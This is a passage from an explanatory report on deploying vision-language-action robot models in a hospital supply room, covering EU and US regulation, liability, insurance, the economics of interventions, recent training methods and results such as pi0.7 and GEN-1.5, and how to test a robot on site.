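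One standard that may apply is ISO 13482:2014, which Lloyd's lists as the standard for personal care robots, including mobile ones that serve people. Lloyd's also warns that regulators have considerable discretion over which robots count as medical devices, so a robot's insurance status can differ between countries. A hospital should ask the integrator to name the applicable standards in writing before signing a contract.

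### European law as of December 2026

Unlike ISO standards, which are voluntary, machinery law is binding. According to CECheck's online guide, *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the EU's Machinery Directive of 2006 applies until 19 January 2027, and the Machinery Regulation replaces it the next day.

If a manufacturer follows a European standard, the authorities presume that its product meets the matching legal requirements. This presumption of conformity applies only while the EU's Official Journal lists the standard. The European edition of ISO 10218's second part shows how its clauses correspond to the 2006 directive. A manufacturer relying on it after 19 January should check whether the Official Journal also lists it under the new Regulation.

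Annex I of the Regulation requires an independent body to assess systems with "self-evolving" behaviour that comes from machine learning if they perform a safety function. If a neural network in the hospital robot determines whether a nurse is close enough for the arm to slow down, it performs a safety function, and the manufacturer may need the independent assessment. The requirement doesn't apply to a network that only controls how the robot grasps a carton, with a conventional laser scanner slowing the arm.

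It is less clear whether a network that stops learning before it is deployed counts as self-evolving. The AI systems that Heinold and colleagues examined did not learn during normal operation; their makers trained them in advance and sometimes updated them later. A buyer should ask the supplier whether it considers its system self-evolving and whether an independent body agrees.

Where the rules on self-evolving behaviour apply, Annex III makes the limits of use a design requirement, because the control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. The manufacturer's risk assessment must also cover hazards from the machine's intended evolution, but only those the manufacturer can foresee.

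The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would have added a second set of requirements, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this on 27 July 2026. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an article from the French workplace-safety organisation Eurogip, explains that the amendment moved machinery to a different section of the AI Act and that the main technical requirements for high-risk AI will become part of the Machinery Regulation. In principle, a manufacturer no longer needs a separate assessment under the AI Act. The IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* describes the aim as avoiding dual certification.

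The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) summarises the postponement of deadlines for AI that stays under the Act's high-risk rules. The National Law Review gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws regulate. A robot that counts as a medical device could face different obligations from one that counts only as machinery, so its classification affects the timetable as well as the standard.

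Manufacturers must still assess risks during the delay. In May 2026, before the amendment became law, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised them to base their assessments on current technical standards until harmonised ones appear. It added that they must consider the state of science and technology if they want to avoid liability. On that advice, a supplier that knows about the research on robot policies ignoring instructions should test its robot for the problem, even if no standard mentions it yet.

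| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force and moves machinery out of the AI Act's direct high-risk requirements |
| 9 December 2026 | Deadline for national laws under the new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after this date |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk obligations begin for uses listed in the AI Act |
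| 2 August 2028 | High-risk obligations begin for AI in products still under the Act's direct requirements |

### Practice in the United States

The United States has no federal safety standard specifically for robots at work. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) relies on general rules, such as those on machine guarding, and on the employer's duty to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. Industry standards give more detailed requirements. The American standard for industrial robots, R15.06, adopts the text of ISO 10218, so a manufacturer can design one arm for both the United States and markets that use the ISO standard. Heinold and colleagues report that the excavator start-up consulted OSHA's guidance and the American National Standards Institute.

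An American employer therefore has more freedom to choose its method, but the word "recognised" raises the same difficulty as "foreseeable" does in Europe, because a hazard that nobody has met is hard to recognise. An employer will find it harder to claim ignorance once a supplier's incident reports or a published study describe the hazard.

### Who pays after an injury

If the arm strikes a nurse in the supply room, she might claim against the hospital as her employer, and the hospital might blame the integrator, the robot's manufacturer or the company that trained the policy. Lloyd's expected liability to shift towards manufacturers and designers as robots spread. It expected particular trouble in healthcare, where it may be unclear whether the clinician was negligent, the robot was defective, or both.

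The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes some of these claims easier. It treats software as a product, and an injured person has to prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. In judging whether a product is defective, a court must consider its reasonably foreseeable use and the effect of any ability to keep learning. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court may presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely.

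The directive covers injury to the nurse but not damage to property used only for work, so the hospital could not use it to claim for a crushed trolley. A robot that reached the market on or before 9 December 2026 generally stays under the 1985 rules. A company that substantially modifies a product and puts it back into service can become liable as a manufacturer, so an integrator that rebuilds the warehouse robot for a ward could take on that liability.

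A written limit also helps to establish who was responsible. If the supplier stated "rigid cartons only" and the hospital loaded the shelves with glass ampoules, the supplier has a defence. The defence is weaker if its salespeople knew about the ampoules and said nothing, because the use was then easy to foresee.

One expert interviewed by Lloyd's thought that a company renting out a robot as a service would carry most of the responsibility, as long as users followed the established guidelines and the equipment met its standards. A hospital that sends a rented robot down a corridor against those guidelines could lose that protection.

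### What insurers need to know

Lloyd's says a robot may need several kinds of insurance, including product liability, cyber, property, business interruption and medical malpractice, and calls a dedicated risk assessment crucial. Public guidance from insurers on robots used outside their assessed purpose is hard to find, so a deployer moving a robot to new work should not assume that the existing policy covers it.

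Whether the insurer pays will depend on the policy's wording and what the insurer knew. In the UK, the Insurance Act 2015 requires a business to give a fair presentation of the risk before it takes out or renews a policy. An insurer that priced cover for a robot in a closed warehouse could argue that a ward full of patients is a different risk. If the robot is moved midway through the policy, any clause about changes in risk matters too. The hospital can avoid much of this uncertainty by sending the insurer its line-by-line comparison and asking for written confirmation of cover.

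Insurers also find unfamiliar work harder to price. Lloyd's expects data from cobots to help insurers understand risks and set premiums, but no such data exists at first for a new setting. The insurer may then charge more, exclude some uses or ask for a limited trial. A hospital can give the insurer better evidence than the supplier's brochure if it has records of earlier failures and of times when a person had to correct or restart the robot.

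### How firms choose tasks

All 11 systems that Heinold and colleagues studied performed routine tasks. They say this is largely because routine work is usually cheaper to automate and brings a more certain return, while a task that varies each time may be easy for a person but very hard for software. They also looked for systems that automate care, teaching and other work centred on people, but these were too rare in practice to include.

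Safety rules affected that calculation at a Slovenian automotive supplier. Its cobot lifts parts of 2.5 to 3.5 kg between workstations, 600 to 700 times a day, while a worker inspects them. The company first judged the cobot safe at its original speed, but checks found that its speed and force exceeded the permitted limits. The company had to slow the cobot down, which made it less cost-efficient. Other jobs required lifting more than the 15 kg its cobots could handle, and the company decided a stronger machine would be too dangerous beside its workers.

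The same company found that introducing a cobot took more time than installing a fully automated robot behind a fence, partly because of the safety standards and testing. It chose fenced robots for some workstations instead. A few projects elsewhere ended because the measures required after the risk assessment were too extensive.

Fencing off a robot is sensible when the hazard is known, but it defeats the purpose of a cobot, which is designed to share a workspace with people. The supply room could not use a fence because nurses have to reach the same shelves as the robot. Firms that can separate people from robots will often do so, and cobots will then be used mainly where separation is impossible and the risks are hardest to assess.

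Several companies told Heinold and colleagues that the available risk assessment tools were too inflexible for modern robots, and one interviewee said that "newer technology demands newer standards". The complaint predates the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, which may have resolved some of it. The companies are well placed to describe the cost of compliance, but all of them had managed to install a system and most had used it for less than five years, so their confidence that the benefits outweigh the risks is weaker evidence.

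### The cost of interventions

Even a robot that never hurts anyone can fail too often to be worth having. Let *N* be the number of picks a day, *p* the task success rate and *t* the minutes that a person spends on each failure. If every failure needs one intervention, the daily staff time is

*N*(1 − *p*)*t*

At 500 picks a day, the hospital robot needs 5 interventions if it succeeds 99% of the time and 50 if it succeeds 90% of the time. If each intervention takes four minutes, that drop in the success rate raises the time staff spend on the robot from 20 minutes a day to 200.

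Whether the robot saves time depends on how long the work takes without it. Suppose a nurse needs 30 seconds to fetch an item by hand, so 500 items take 250 minutes.

| Success rate | Interventions a day | Staff time on interventions | Staff time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5 | 20 minutes | 230 minutes |
| 95% | 25 | 100 minutes | 150 minutes |
| 91.4% | 43 | 172 minutes | 78 minutes |
| 90% | 50 | 200 minutes | 50 minutes |
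| 87.5% | 62.5 | 250 minutes | None |

The 91.4% row is for the supply room, which has a larger share of soft pouches. The robot would save only about a third as much time there as it would at 99%.

A robot can save staff time and still lose the hospital money. Lloyd's reported in 2019 that companies could hire a Universal Robots cobot from £65 a day. A mobile arm with a VLA would probably cost more, but £65 will do as an illustration. If an hour of staff time costs £20, the robot saves about £77 a day at 99% success, which leaves £12 after the hire charge. At 95% success it saves £50, so the hospital loses £15 a day.

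If a new risk assessment costs £20,000, another assumed figure, the hospital would need more than four and a half years to recover it at £12 a day. A site with 1,000 picks a day and the same success rate would save about £153 a day, keep £88 after the hire charge and recover the cost in under eight months. The assessment costs the same however often the robot does the task, so rare and varied tasks are the hardest to justify. This gives deployers a reason to avoid unfamiliar work even when they believe the robot could do it safely.

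The formula leaves out the disruption that interventions cause to other work. Fifty interventions spread over a 24-hour day would mean one about every 29 minutes, including at night, when few nurses are on duty. The formula also counts only failures that somebody notices. A robot that delivers the wrong syringe without raising an alarm therefore looks cheaper than one that stops and asks for help, although the hospital should much prefer the one that stops.

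### When caution keeps people in danger

When robots are kept out of unfamiliar work, people do it instead, and some of it is dangerous. Heinold and colleagues describe a Norwegian gas company whose inspectors used to climb into gas tanks. The company developed two robots to enter the tanks, and the inspectors now operate them from outside. If the company had waited for a robot with a long record of working inside its tanks, inspectors would have kept climbing into them.

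Lloyd's gives the example of a worker who tends a hazardous machine and could lose a finger in it. A cobot could tend the machine instead, but it might bump into the worker and cause a lesser injury. One expert reported that health and safety staff favoured using the cobot in such cases because overall safety improves. Companies hesitated, fearing they would be sued for installing an unsafe robot.

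The two risks have to be compared by the severity of injuries as well as their number. If workers lose one finger to the machine every 20 years and the cobot would cause two bruises a year, counting injuries alone would make the cobot look 40 times worse, though most workers would surely accept the bruises. Assessing only the robot's risks is similarly misleading, because it leaves out what happens without the robot.

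Inspectors can also limit how cobots are used. Two of the experts told Lloyd's that health inspectors in the UK were more cautious about cobots than inspectors elsewhere in the EU, and often insisted on full guarding. These are impressions from before 2019, and neither expert offered figures. Caution is also easier to justify when nobody knows how often the new robot will fail. The lost finger is a known risk, but the estimate of two bruises a year could be badly wrong in a workplace that is new to the robot.

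The argument for accepting an unfamiliar robot is therefore strongest when the work is dangerous for the people now doing it and the robot would fail away from people. A robot that gets stuck in an empty gas tank is expensive but unlikely to hurt anyone. The argument is much weaker for the supply room, because fetching dressings rarely injures anyone and the robot would fail among nurses. The same hospital might have a better case for a robot that hauls supplies, such as Aethon's TUG, which Lloyd's says can carry up to 400 kg and spare nurses heavy loads.

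## Training robots to cope with what they have not seen

If a hospital cannot make its supply room resemble a warehouse, it can ask the supplier to train the robot for the room. Several training methods prepare robots for unfamiliar conditions, but each helps only with particular kinds of novelty. For example, a robot that has learned to ignore the colour of a carton may still drop a bag of saline.

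### Practice in varied simulations

Simulation is a cheap source of variety. In domain randomisation, engineers change the simulated room at every attempt:

1. They build a model of the arm, the shelf and the packs in software that calculates how objects move.
2. Before each attempt, the software draws new settings at random, such as the colours, the lighting, the camera angle, and the position and weight of each pack.
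3. The policy attempts the pick, and training adjusts it to do well across all the settings.
4. The engineers then run the policy on the real robot. If the settings varied enough, the real room looks like one more random draw.

If *ξ* stands for the settings and *J* for the loss on an attempt, training looks for the policy *π* with the lowest average loss, E<sub>*ξ*~*p*</sub>[*J*(*π*, *ξ*)]. The distribution *p* contains only what the engineers chose to vary, so, like an assessor's list of hazards, it can omit what nobody thought to include. The method suits new appearances and positions, as well as physical properties that are easy to simulate, such as the weight of a rigid carton. A sagging, half-empty bag and a hurried nurse are both much harder to simulate.

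### Demonstrations from many homes, other robots and the web

Another way to prepare a robot for unfamiliar rooms is to record demonstrations in many real ones. Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, did this for *π*<sub>0.5</sub>, its VLA from 2025. It used about 400 hours of recordings of wheeled, two-armed robots doing housework in about 100 homes (Black, Brown and colleagues, *π0.5*). These recordings were a small part of the training data, and 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training came from other sources, including fixed arms in other homes, laboratory robots, and captioned images from the web.

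To measure the effect of variety, the researchers trained versions of the model on mobile-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. They gave each version the same number of different examples, so any improvement had to come from the variety of locations. Performance on chores in unfamiliar mock homes generally rose with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes.

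That comparison is encouraging for anyone deploying a robot at a new site without recordings from it. However, the test homes had drawers, sinks and laundry baskets like those in the recordings. Recordings from a hundred kitchens would probably prepare a robot much better for another kitchen than for a hospital supply room.

Black and colleagues also removed one source of training data at a time. Without the data from other robots, the model did markedly worse at both chores and following instructions. Without the web data, it did about as well at the chores but significantly worse at picking up objects from categories that the robot recordings lacked, probably because the captioned images in the web data connect the names of many objects with their appearance. Such images can help a robot find a catheter on a shelf, but they don't contain arm movements or information about how hard to grip.

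Web data also helped the model choose its next step. When someone asks for a clean bedroom, *π*<sub>0.5</sub> first outputs a short subtask *s*, such as "pick up the pillow", and then the movements *a* for that subtask:

*π*(*a*, *s* | *o*, *l*) = *π*(*s* | *o*, *l*) × *π*(*a* | *o*, *s*)

The robot's movements depend on the subtask and the observation, and only indirectly on the original instruction, so the arm may perfectly carry out a subtask that the model was wrong to choose. To train the model to choose subtasks, experts also recorded themselves directing the robot step by step in words. These recordings made up only about 11% of the mobile-robot examples used to train this choice, but performance dropped significantly without them.

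In three real homes that were not in the training data, the robots put dishes in sinks, laundry in baskets and items in drawers. Each task took about two to five minutes. Black and colleagues report consistent success on a variety of tasks, but also persistent problems with unfamiliar drawer handles and cabinets that were hard to open. The arm sometimes blocked the robot's view of the spill it was meant to wipe, and the robot sometimes opened and closed a drawer repeatedly.

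These results seem to conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues, who found that *π*<sub>0.5</sub> usually reached for an object's old location in simulation. But the version they tested had received extra training on a small set of scenes where objects kept their places. Remembering an object's position is of little use when training covers 104 locations. A hospital that gives a broadly trained model extra training on one shelf where objects stay in place may therefore bring back the habit of reaching for remembered positions.

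More varied data does not make a robot safe around people either. *π*<sub>0.5</sub> sends target positions straight to the motor controllers, with no separate collision detection. A cobot that uses such a policy needs safety functions that work whatever the policy outputs.

### Corrections and the robot's own practice

Demonstrations mostly show work going well, so a robot has few examples to follow once its errors begin to compound. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy in their 2010 paper on no-regret learning, which collects examples from the states that the policy itself reaches:

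1. Engineers train a first policy on ordinary demonstrations.
2. The robot attempts the task, and the engineers record the situations it gets into.
3. An expert supplies the right movement for those situations.
4. The engineers add these examples to the training data, retrain the policy and repeat the process.

In a common variation, a supervisor takes over the controls when the robot goes wrong. For the bag of saline, the new data would include the view of a bag gripped off-centre and a movement that recovers from the bad grip. This prepares the robot for problems that arise during practice, with the objects used there, but not for a new product that arrives a month later.

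A robot can also practise without an expert, through reinforcement learning. It attempts a task and receives a score, and training makes the movements that led to better scores more likely. The robot can become faster than its demonstrators, but it needs many attempts and some will fail, so a hospital would want it to practise with dummy ampoules. The score also has to include everything that matters. If it counts only deliveries, training will not discourage the robot from knocking other packs off the shelf as it reaches for the right one.

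Physical Intelligence used reinforcement learning to train specialised versions of a later model, *π*\*<sub>0.6</sub>, to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble boxes. It then trained one general model on recordings of these versions doing the tasks.

### How *π*<sub>0.7</sub> learns from good and bad recordings

That general model is *π*<sub>0.7</sub>, which the company announced in April 2026. It has about five billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026). Its training data include good and bad demonstrations, corrections by people, attempts by earlier models, videos of people and material from the web.

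Mixing recordings that differ in method and quality can make a policy worse. Suppose one person folds a shirt by the sleeves, another folds it by the hem, and a third drops it. A policy trained on all three may blend them into a movement that doesn't fold the shirt. *π*<sub>0.7</sub> therefore receives extra information about what each recording shows and how well the task went.

| Information | Where it comes from in training | Where it comes from at work |
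|---|---|---|
| Subtask instruction, such as "open the fridge door" | People describe each step of a recording | A second network or a person supplies the next step |
| Goal images, which show how the scene should look soon | Later frames of the recording, and generated images | An image generator draws them from the current camera view and the subtask |
| Quality labels | The length of the recording, a score from 1 to 5, and whether a mistake occurred | The robot's operators request a fast attempt, a score of 5 and no mistakes |

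A goal image can show details that words leave out, such as where the gripper should hold a door handle. During training, the software randomly removes parts of this information so that the model can also work without them.

Ai and colleagues used laundry tasks to test whether the quality labels helped. They sorted the demonstrations by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30%, the best 50%, the best 80% and all of them, with and without labels. The models with labels kept improving as the researchers added worse demonstrations, while those without labels could get worse. In a separate test, leaving recordings of earlier models' attempts out of the training data reduced performance on every task. A company can therefore use records of its robots' failures for training, provided somebody labels them.

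Generating a set of goal images takes 1.25 seconds on four high-end graphics processors, and the robot keeps moving in the meantime. The software requests a new set when the subtask changes or after four seconds, so if a nurse moves a tray, the goal image may still show it in its old place. The policy also receives current camera images, which may help it detect the change.

### New rooms and unusual instructions

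Ai and colleagues tested *π*<sub>0.7</sub> in 14 scenarios across four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. In each scenario, the robot received three to six instructions for work such as tidying, opening furniture or cleaning up a spill. *π*<sub>0.7</sub> followed a high share of the instructions overall and clearly outperformed *π*<sub>0.5</sub> and *π*<sub>0.6</sub>.

The score counts individual instructions, so it is more generous than a count of completed scenarios. A robot with a 90% chance of following each instruction, independently of the others, would complete a sequence of five only 59% of the time.

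Two further tests addressed policies' tendency to ignore instructions. In the training data, robots always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, so the researchers asked for the reverse. They also asked the robot to move food from a microwave to a fridge, although the recordings only showed food being moved from the fridge to the microwave. *π*<sub>0.7</sub> did much better than the earlier models at both, although it needed the goal images for the microwave task. A supplier could run a similar test by asking the robot for an item other than the one usually picked from a particular shelf.

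*π*<sub>0.7</sub> also handled indirect requests better than its predecessors, such as a request for the object a person would use to eat soup. A nurse's request for "something for a nosebleed" is similarly indirect, but choosing a dressing takes medical knowledge, and a wrong choice could harm a patient.

### Folding shirts with an unfamiliar robot

A method that transfers skills between robots would spare a company from recording every task again on each new arm. Ai and colleagues tested this on laundry folding with a pair of UR5e industrial arms from Universal Robots. The training data included other tasks on these arms but no folding. Most of the folding demonstrations came from a smaller, lighter two-armed robot.

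The researchers compared *π*<sub>0.7</sub> with ten operators, who steered the arms remotely. They had an average of 375 hours of experience across all robots and ranked in the top 2% of the company's operators. None had folded a shirt with the UR5e arms before. Each made three attempts without practice, starting with the shirt flat on the table, as it was for *π*<sub>0.7</sub>.

| | Average progress through the task | Success rate |
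|---|---|---|
| Operators | 90.9% | 80.6% |
| *π*<sub>0.7</sub> with goal images | 85.6% | 80% |

In the recordings, operators of the smaller robot often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table. *π*<sub>0.7</sub> instead gripped vertically, which suited the larger arms better.

The experts in the comparison were making their first attempts at steering heavy arms, which Ai and colleagues say are hard to control precisely. People folding by hand would do far better, and the operators would probably improve with practice. With only thirty attempts, an observed success rate of 80% is also compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 63% to 90%. Still, the result is good evidence that a skill can transfer to a different robot, as long as both the robot and the skill appear somewhere in the training data.

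### Teaching the air fryer task by speaking

For a task that is new as a whole, Physical Intelligence tried spoken coaching. The robot had to open an air fryer, pick up a sweet potato, put it in the basket and close the machine. Without help, it completed part of the task after a few false starts, according to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026). The coaching then worked in three stages:

1. A person gave one instruction at a time, such as "open the air fryer", and the robot carried each one out.
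2. The researchers recorded these instructions along with what the robot's cameras saw.
3. They trained a second network on the recordings to choose the next instruction, so that the robot could do the task without a coach.

Across five new tasks, the robots did roughly as well with this network as with a live coach, and nobody had to record new arm movements. The method therefore suits tasks that combine movements the robot can already make, but coaching would not help much with a catheter that the gripper cannot hold.

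Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) gives success rates of 5% without guidance and 95% with it. Clubic's *Cette IA permettrait aux robots d'exécuter des tâches qu’ils n’ont jamais apprises* reports that researchers raised the success rate by rephrasing the instructions, without changing the model. A nurse who has never coached a robot might therefore get worse results than the researchers did from the same machine.

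The novelty of the task is debatable. Physical Intelligence searched its data and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with others from DROID, a public collection of robot recordings. The company described these as quite different from its own test. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that in the DROID video an arm opens an air fryer drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is very close to loading a sweet potato.

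Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot establish which tasks are truly unseen in such a large dataset. They argue that this makes little practical difference, because they want the model to recombine familiar skills. That is a fair answer for someone who only wants the air fryer loaded. It is less helpful to a deployer who wants to predict how the robot will do on its next new task, because a success that relied on a close match in the dataset is weak evidence about a task without one.

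The paper reports success rates that are often above 90% for tasks in the training data, and 60–80% for unseen tasks or unseen combinations of task and robot. Even 80% is below the 87.5% at which the hospital robot would break even on staff time.

### Learning from hours, minutes or one demonstration

Most people who deploy robots will therefore need to adapt a general model to their own work. Physical Intelligence offers this as a service, described in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026). Customers upload recordings of their task, the company uses them to train the model further on its own computers, and the robot receives its movement commands over the internet.

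The amount of data this takes has fallen quickly. GEN-1, the model behind the washer recoveries, needed only about an hour of robot data per task. Generalist published comparisons on three of its tasks with its earlier model, GEN-0, and with a version without pretraining.

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
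| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

GEN-1's pretraining included no robot data, so both the robot and the task were new to the model when the hour of extra training began. Both were familiar by the time of the test. The 99% therefore measures how well the model learns a task and gives little information about how it handles surprises.

The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi reports lower figures on tasks that are probably harder. In *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, Guo, Jin and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model on more than 100,000 hours of recordings from people using handheld grippers. Writing descriptions by hand would have taken too long, so another AI model described how the scene changed in each short clip. The researchers then adapted the pretrained model to robot arms and ordinary instructions, using over 10,000 hours of robot data.

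With less than ten hours of data per task on average, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded in 75% of attempts across four new tasks, compared with 40% for *π*<sub>0.5</sub>. The Decoder's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1 shows that more data beats bigger models* lists the tasks as packaging a phone, loading a washing machine, feeding paper into a printer and packing a box. The comparison may favor Xiaomi, which ran the test itself in July 2026 and used a rival model from 2025, although the newer *π*<sub>0.7</sub> had come out three months earlier.

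Generalist went further in August 2026 with GEN-1.5, which can learn a short task in two ways. One is a very small amount of extra training. If *θ* stands for the model's internal numbers and *D* for the demonstrations, each training step makes the change

*θ* ← *θ* − *η*∇*L*(*θ*, *D*)

where *L* is the model's error on the demonstrations, ∇*L* is the direction in which that error rises fastest, and *η* sets the size of the step. According to Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, ten such steps on five minutes of data per task gave an average success rate of 83% across ten short tasks. The five minutes contained about 50 demonstrations.

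The other way leaves *θ* unchanged. Someone performs the task once with handheld grippers, and the recording *d* becomes part of the model's input, so the policy computes *π*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*a* | *o*, *d*). The robot can start immediately. Its average success rate on the same ten tasks, which included opening jars and taking money out of a wallet, was 59%. The demonstrations lasted only 3 to 12 seconds because they had to share the model's 30-second memory with the robot's current observations.

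Simulation can also help. GEN-1.5 was pretrained without simulated data, but a demonstration recorded in a simulator was enough for the real robot to attempt some tasks.

Ted Xiao, a researcher who worked on Google DeepMind's robot models, called learning from one demonstration a "holy grail" of robotics and GEN-1.5 the best result so far, according to *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* (Li Yuan, 2026). Generalist itself is more cautious about what the robot learns. It compares learning from one demonstration to reminding the model of something it nearly knows, and says that skills learned this way are more brittle than those from extra training.

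GEN-1.5 also improvises. After five minutes of demonstrations with a brush, it used a banana to sweep a block into a bowl. Given a dustpan instead, it lifted the block and tipped it in. Generalist searched almost 1.9 million scenes from its pretraining data for similar activities and found nothing that closely resembled the dustpan method. It also reports that improvisation becomes stronger with fewer training steps. Improvisation is a drawback for a hospital that wants predictable behaviour. Some of the models sorted blocks by colour when their demonstrations only showed a block going into a bowl. A robot that reorganised a medicine shelf unasked could cause real trouble.

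Both of GEN-1.5's averages are also below the supply room's break-even rate, but they might still be good enough for a trial on dummy packs. The trial would show within a day whether longer training is worth paying for.

### What "unseen" meant in each test

The developers ran all of these tests themselves, chose the tasks and decided what counted as success. Clubic notes that there is no common method for independently checking the *π*<sub>0.7</sub> results. The word "unseen" also covers quite different situations.

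| Test | What was new | What the model already had | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *π*<sub>0.5</sub> in real homes | Three homes and the objects in them | Similar chores in about 100 other homes | Success on a variety of chores, with some persistent mistakes |
| *π*<sub>0.7</sub> in kitchens and bedrooms | Six rooms and many of the instructions | Similar household actions elsewhere | Clearly better than *π*<sub>0.5</sub> and *π*<sub>0.6</sub> |
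| *π*<sub>0.7</sub> folding shirts | The combination of robot and task | Folding on other robots, and other tasks on this one | 80% |
| *π*<sub>0.7</sub> loading an air fryer | The task, as far as the company could tell | A few recordings of air fryers, one of them very similar | 5% alone, 95% with guidance |
| GEN-1 | The robot and the task, before extra training | About an hour of robot data on each task | 99% |
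| GEN-1.5 | Ten short tasks not deliberately added to pretraining | Five minutes of data, or one demonstration | 83% or 59% |
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | Four tasks, before extra training | Under ten hours of data per task on average | 75% |

None of these tests measured how a robot responds when a person behaves unexpectedly. For a cobot, this is the most serious gap in the evidence. Success in an unfamiliar kitchen does not show that a robot will stop when a nurse reaches across the shelf, because the two situations are new in different ways.

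### The dispute over whether more data will be enough

Robotics companies hope that their models will keep improving with more data, as language models did. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, gives a formula for the improvement:

*L*(*D*) = (*D*<sub>c</sub> / *D*)<sup>*α*</sup>

Here *D* is the amount of pretraining data, *L* is the model's error in predicting the next movement after extra training on a task, and *D*<sub>c</sub> and *α* are constants estimated from experiments. Generalist found this pattern in all the tasks it measured, and declared that "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". At the time it had 270,000 hours of data and was adding 10,000 a week.

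The formula is more encouraging the larger *α* is, because halving the error takes 2<sup>1/*α*</sup> times as much data. If *α* were 0.5, Generalist would need four times as much, which it could collect in about 81 weeks at that rate. If *α* were 0.1, it would need 1,024 times as much, which would take more than 500 years. Faster collection would shorten both times by the same factor.

A lower prediction error does not guarantee that the robot will complete a task, because small errors can compound, but both companies have evidence that prediction error and task success are related. Generalist found that more pretraining raised success rates on real robots, in tests where the evaluators did not know which model they were judging. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reports that models with more pretraining data also did better in unfamiliar surroundings.

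Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that data collection can soon close what he calls the "data gap" between robots and language models. He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. The half million hours of data used to train GEN-1 amount to 57 years, less than a thousandth as much.

One objection to Goldberg's comparison is that an hour of reading and an hour of handling objects are not comparable, and nobody knows how many hours a useful robot needs. The experiments also suggest that hours are the wrong measure. Generalist itself concluded that the quality and diversity of data matter more than volume. *π*<sub>0.5</sub> improved when its data came from more locations, even though the number of examples stayed the same. *π*<sub>0.7</sub> did much worse on new short tasks when Ai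 and colleagues removed the most diverse 20% of its robot data than when they removed a random 20%. These findings weaken Goldberg's comparison, but they also make Generalist's total hours a poor guide to how well its models will work in a hospital.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the vacuum-cleaner maker iRobot, argues that more video will not teach robots to use their hands as people do, because human dexterity depends on touch, which cameras do not record. In the supply room, for example, a full ampoule and a cracked one may look the same to a camera, but a person who picked them up would feel the difference immediately.

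GEN-1's record at folding boxes and packing phones shows that robots can do some delicate work without human-like touch, at least with familiar objects. Generalist argues that people wearing its sensors move more naturally than remote operators, who cannot feel what they are holding. This improves the recorded movements but does not give the robot a sense of touch while it works. GEN-1.5 takes input from sensors other than cameras, so developers could add touch to such models. Brooks's objection is therefore strongest against training on video alone.

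Understanding AI (2026), a newsletter, makes the more practical objection that companies can usually train a robot for one task with enough effort, but conventional automation already does most of the jobs that would justify the expense. Physical Intelligence earlier taught robots ten everyday tasks from a public challenge, including peeling an orange and turning a sock inside out. The sock task alone required about eight hours of successful demonstrations. The robots succeeded 52% of the time and took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all of the tasks.

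*π*<sub>0.7</sub> partly addresses this: it performed several of the same tasks about as well as the specialised models, without extra training for each one. However, its general training data included those tasks, so the result shows that one model can replace several specialised ones, but not that it can do without the demonstrations.

The newsletter's other example resembles the hospital's problem. At a pharmaceutical warehouse in China, a robot from the company Galbot took about 40 seconds to move each box from a shelf to a chute, and Galbot had to retrain it for every new product. Galbot said newer installations were twice as fast. Demonstrations for 200 products would take under 17 hours at five minutes each, or 200 hours at an hour each. A hospital can ask the supplier whether its own products would need closer to five minutes or an hour each, and what success rate the robot reaches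 after training.

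## Testing a robot in a new context before it goes to work

A supplier that has retrained its robot on the hospital's products will usually quote a success rate that its staff measured on the supplier's own shelves. The hospital still needs to test the robot in its own supply room before the robot works among nurses, and should write the test plan before the first pick, because anyone who has just watched a robot nearly succeed is tempted to count the attempt as a success.

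### A procedure for the supply room

The test has five steps:

1. The hospital chooses the conditions to vary, such as the products, their positions, the lighting, the wording of requests and the people nearby. Its line-by-line comparison with the warehouse already lists most of them.
2. The testers change one condition at a time, at several strengths, and then change conditions together.
3. Before they start, they write down what counts as success, what counts as harm and how many attempts they will make.
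4. People who did not train the robot fill the shelves, type the requests and score the results.
5. The testers record how each attempt failed as well as how many failed.

Testing a robot with only a mild change can hide a serious weakness. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tests simulated robots under disturbances of three strengths, including robots run by GR00T-N1.7, a VLA from the chipmaker NVIDIA. At the mildest setting, GR00T-N1.7 succeeded 63% of the time with a shifted camera, 61% with typing errors and 62% with changed brightness. At the strongest setting, those rates were 29%, 42.5% and 61%. Testers also can't assume that a stronger disturbance will be harder for the robot, since the success rate rose from 72% to 81.5% as the disturbance from distracting objects increased.

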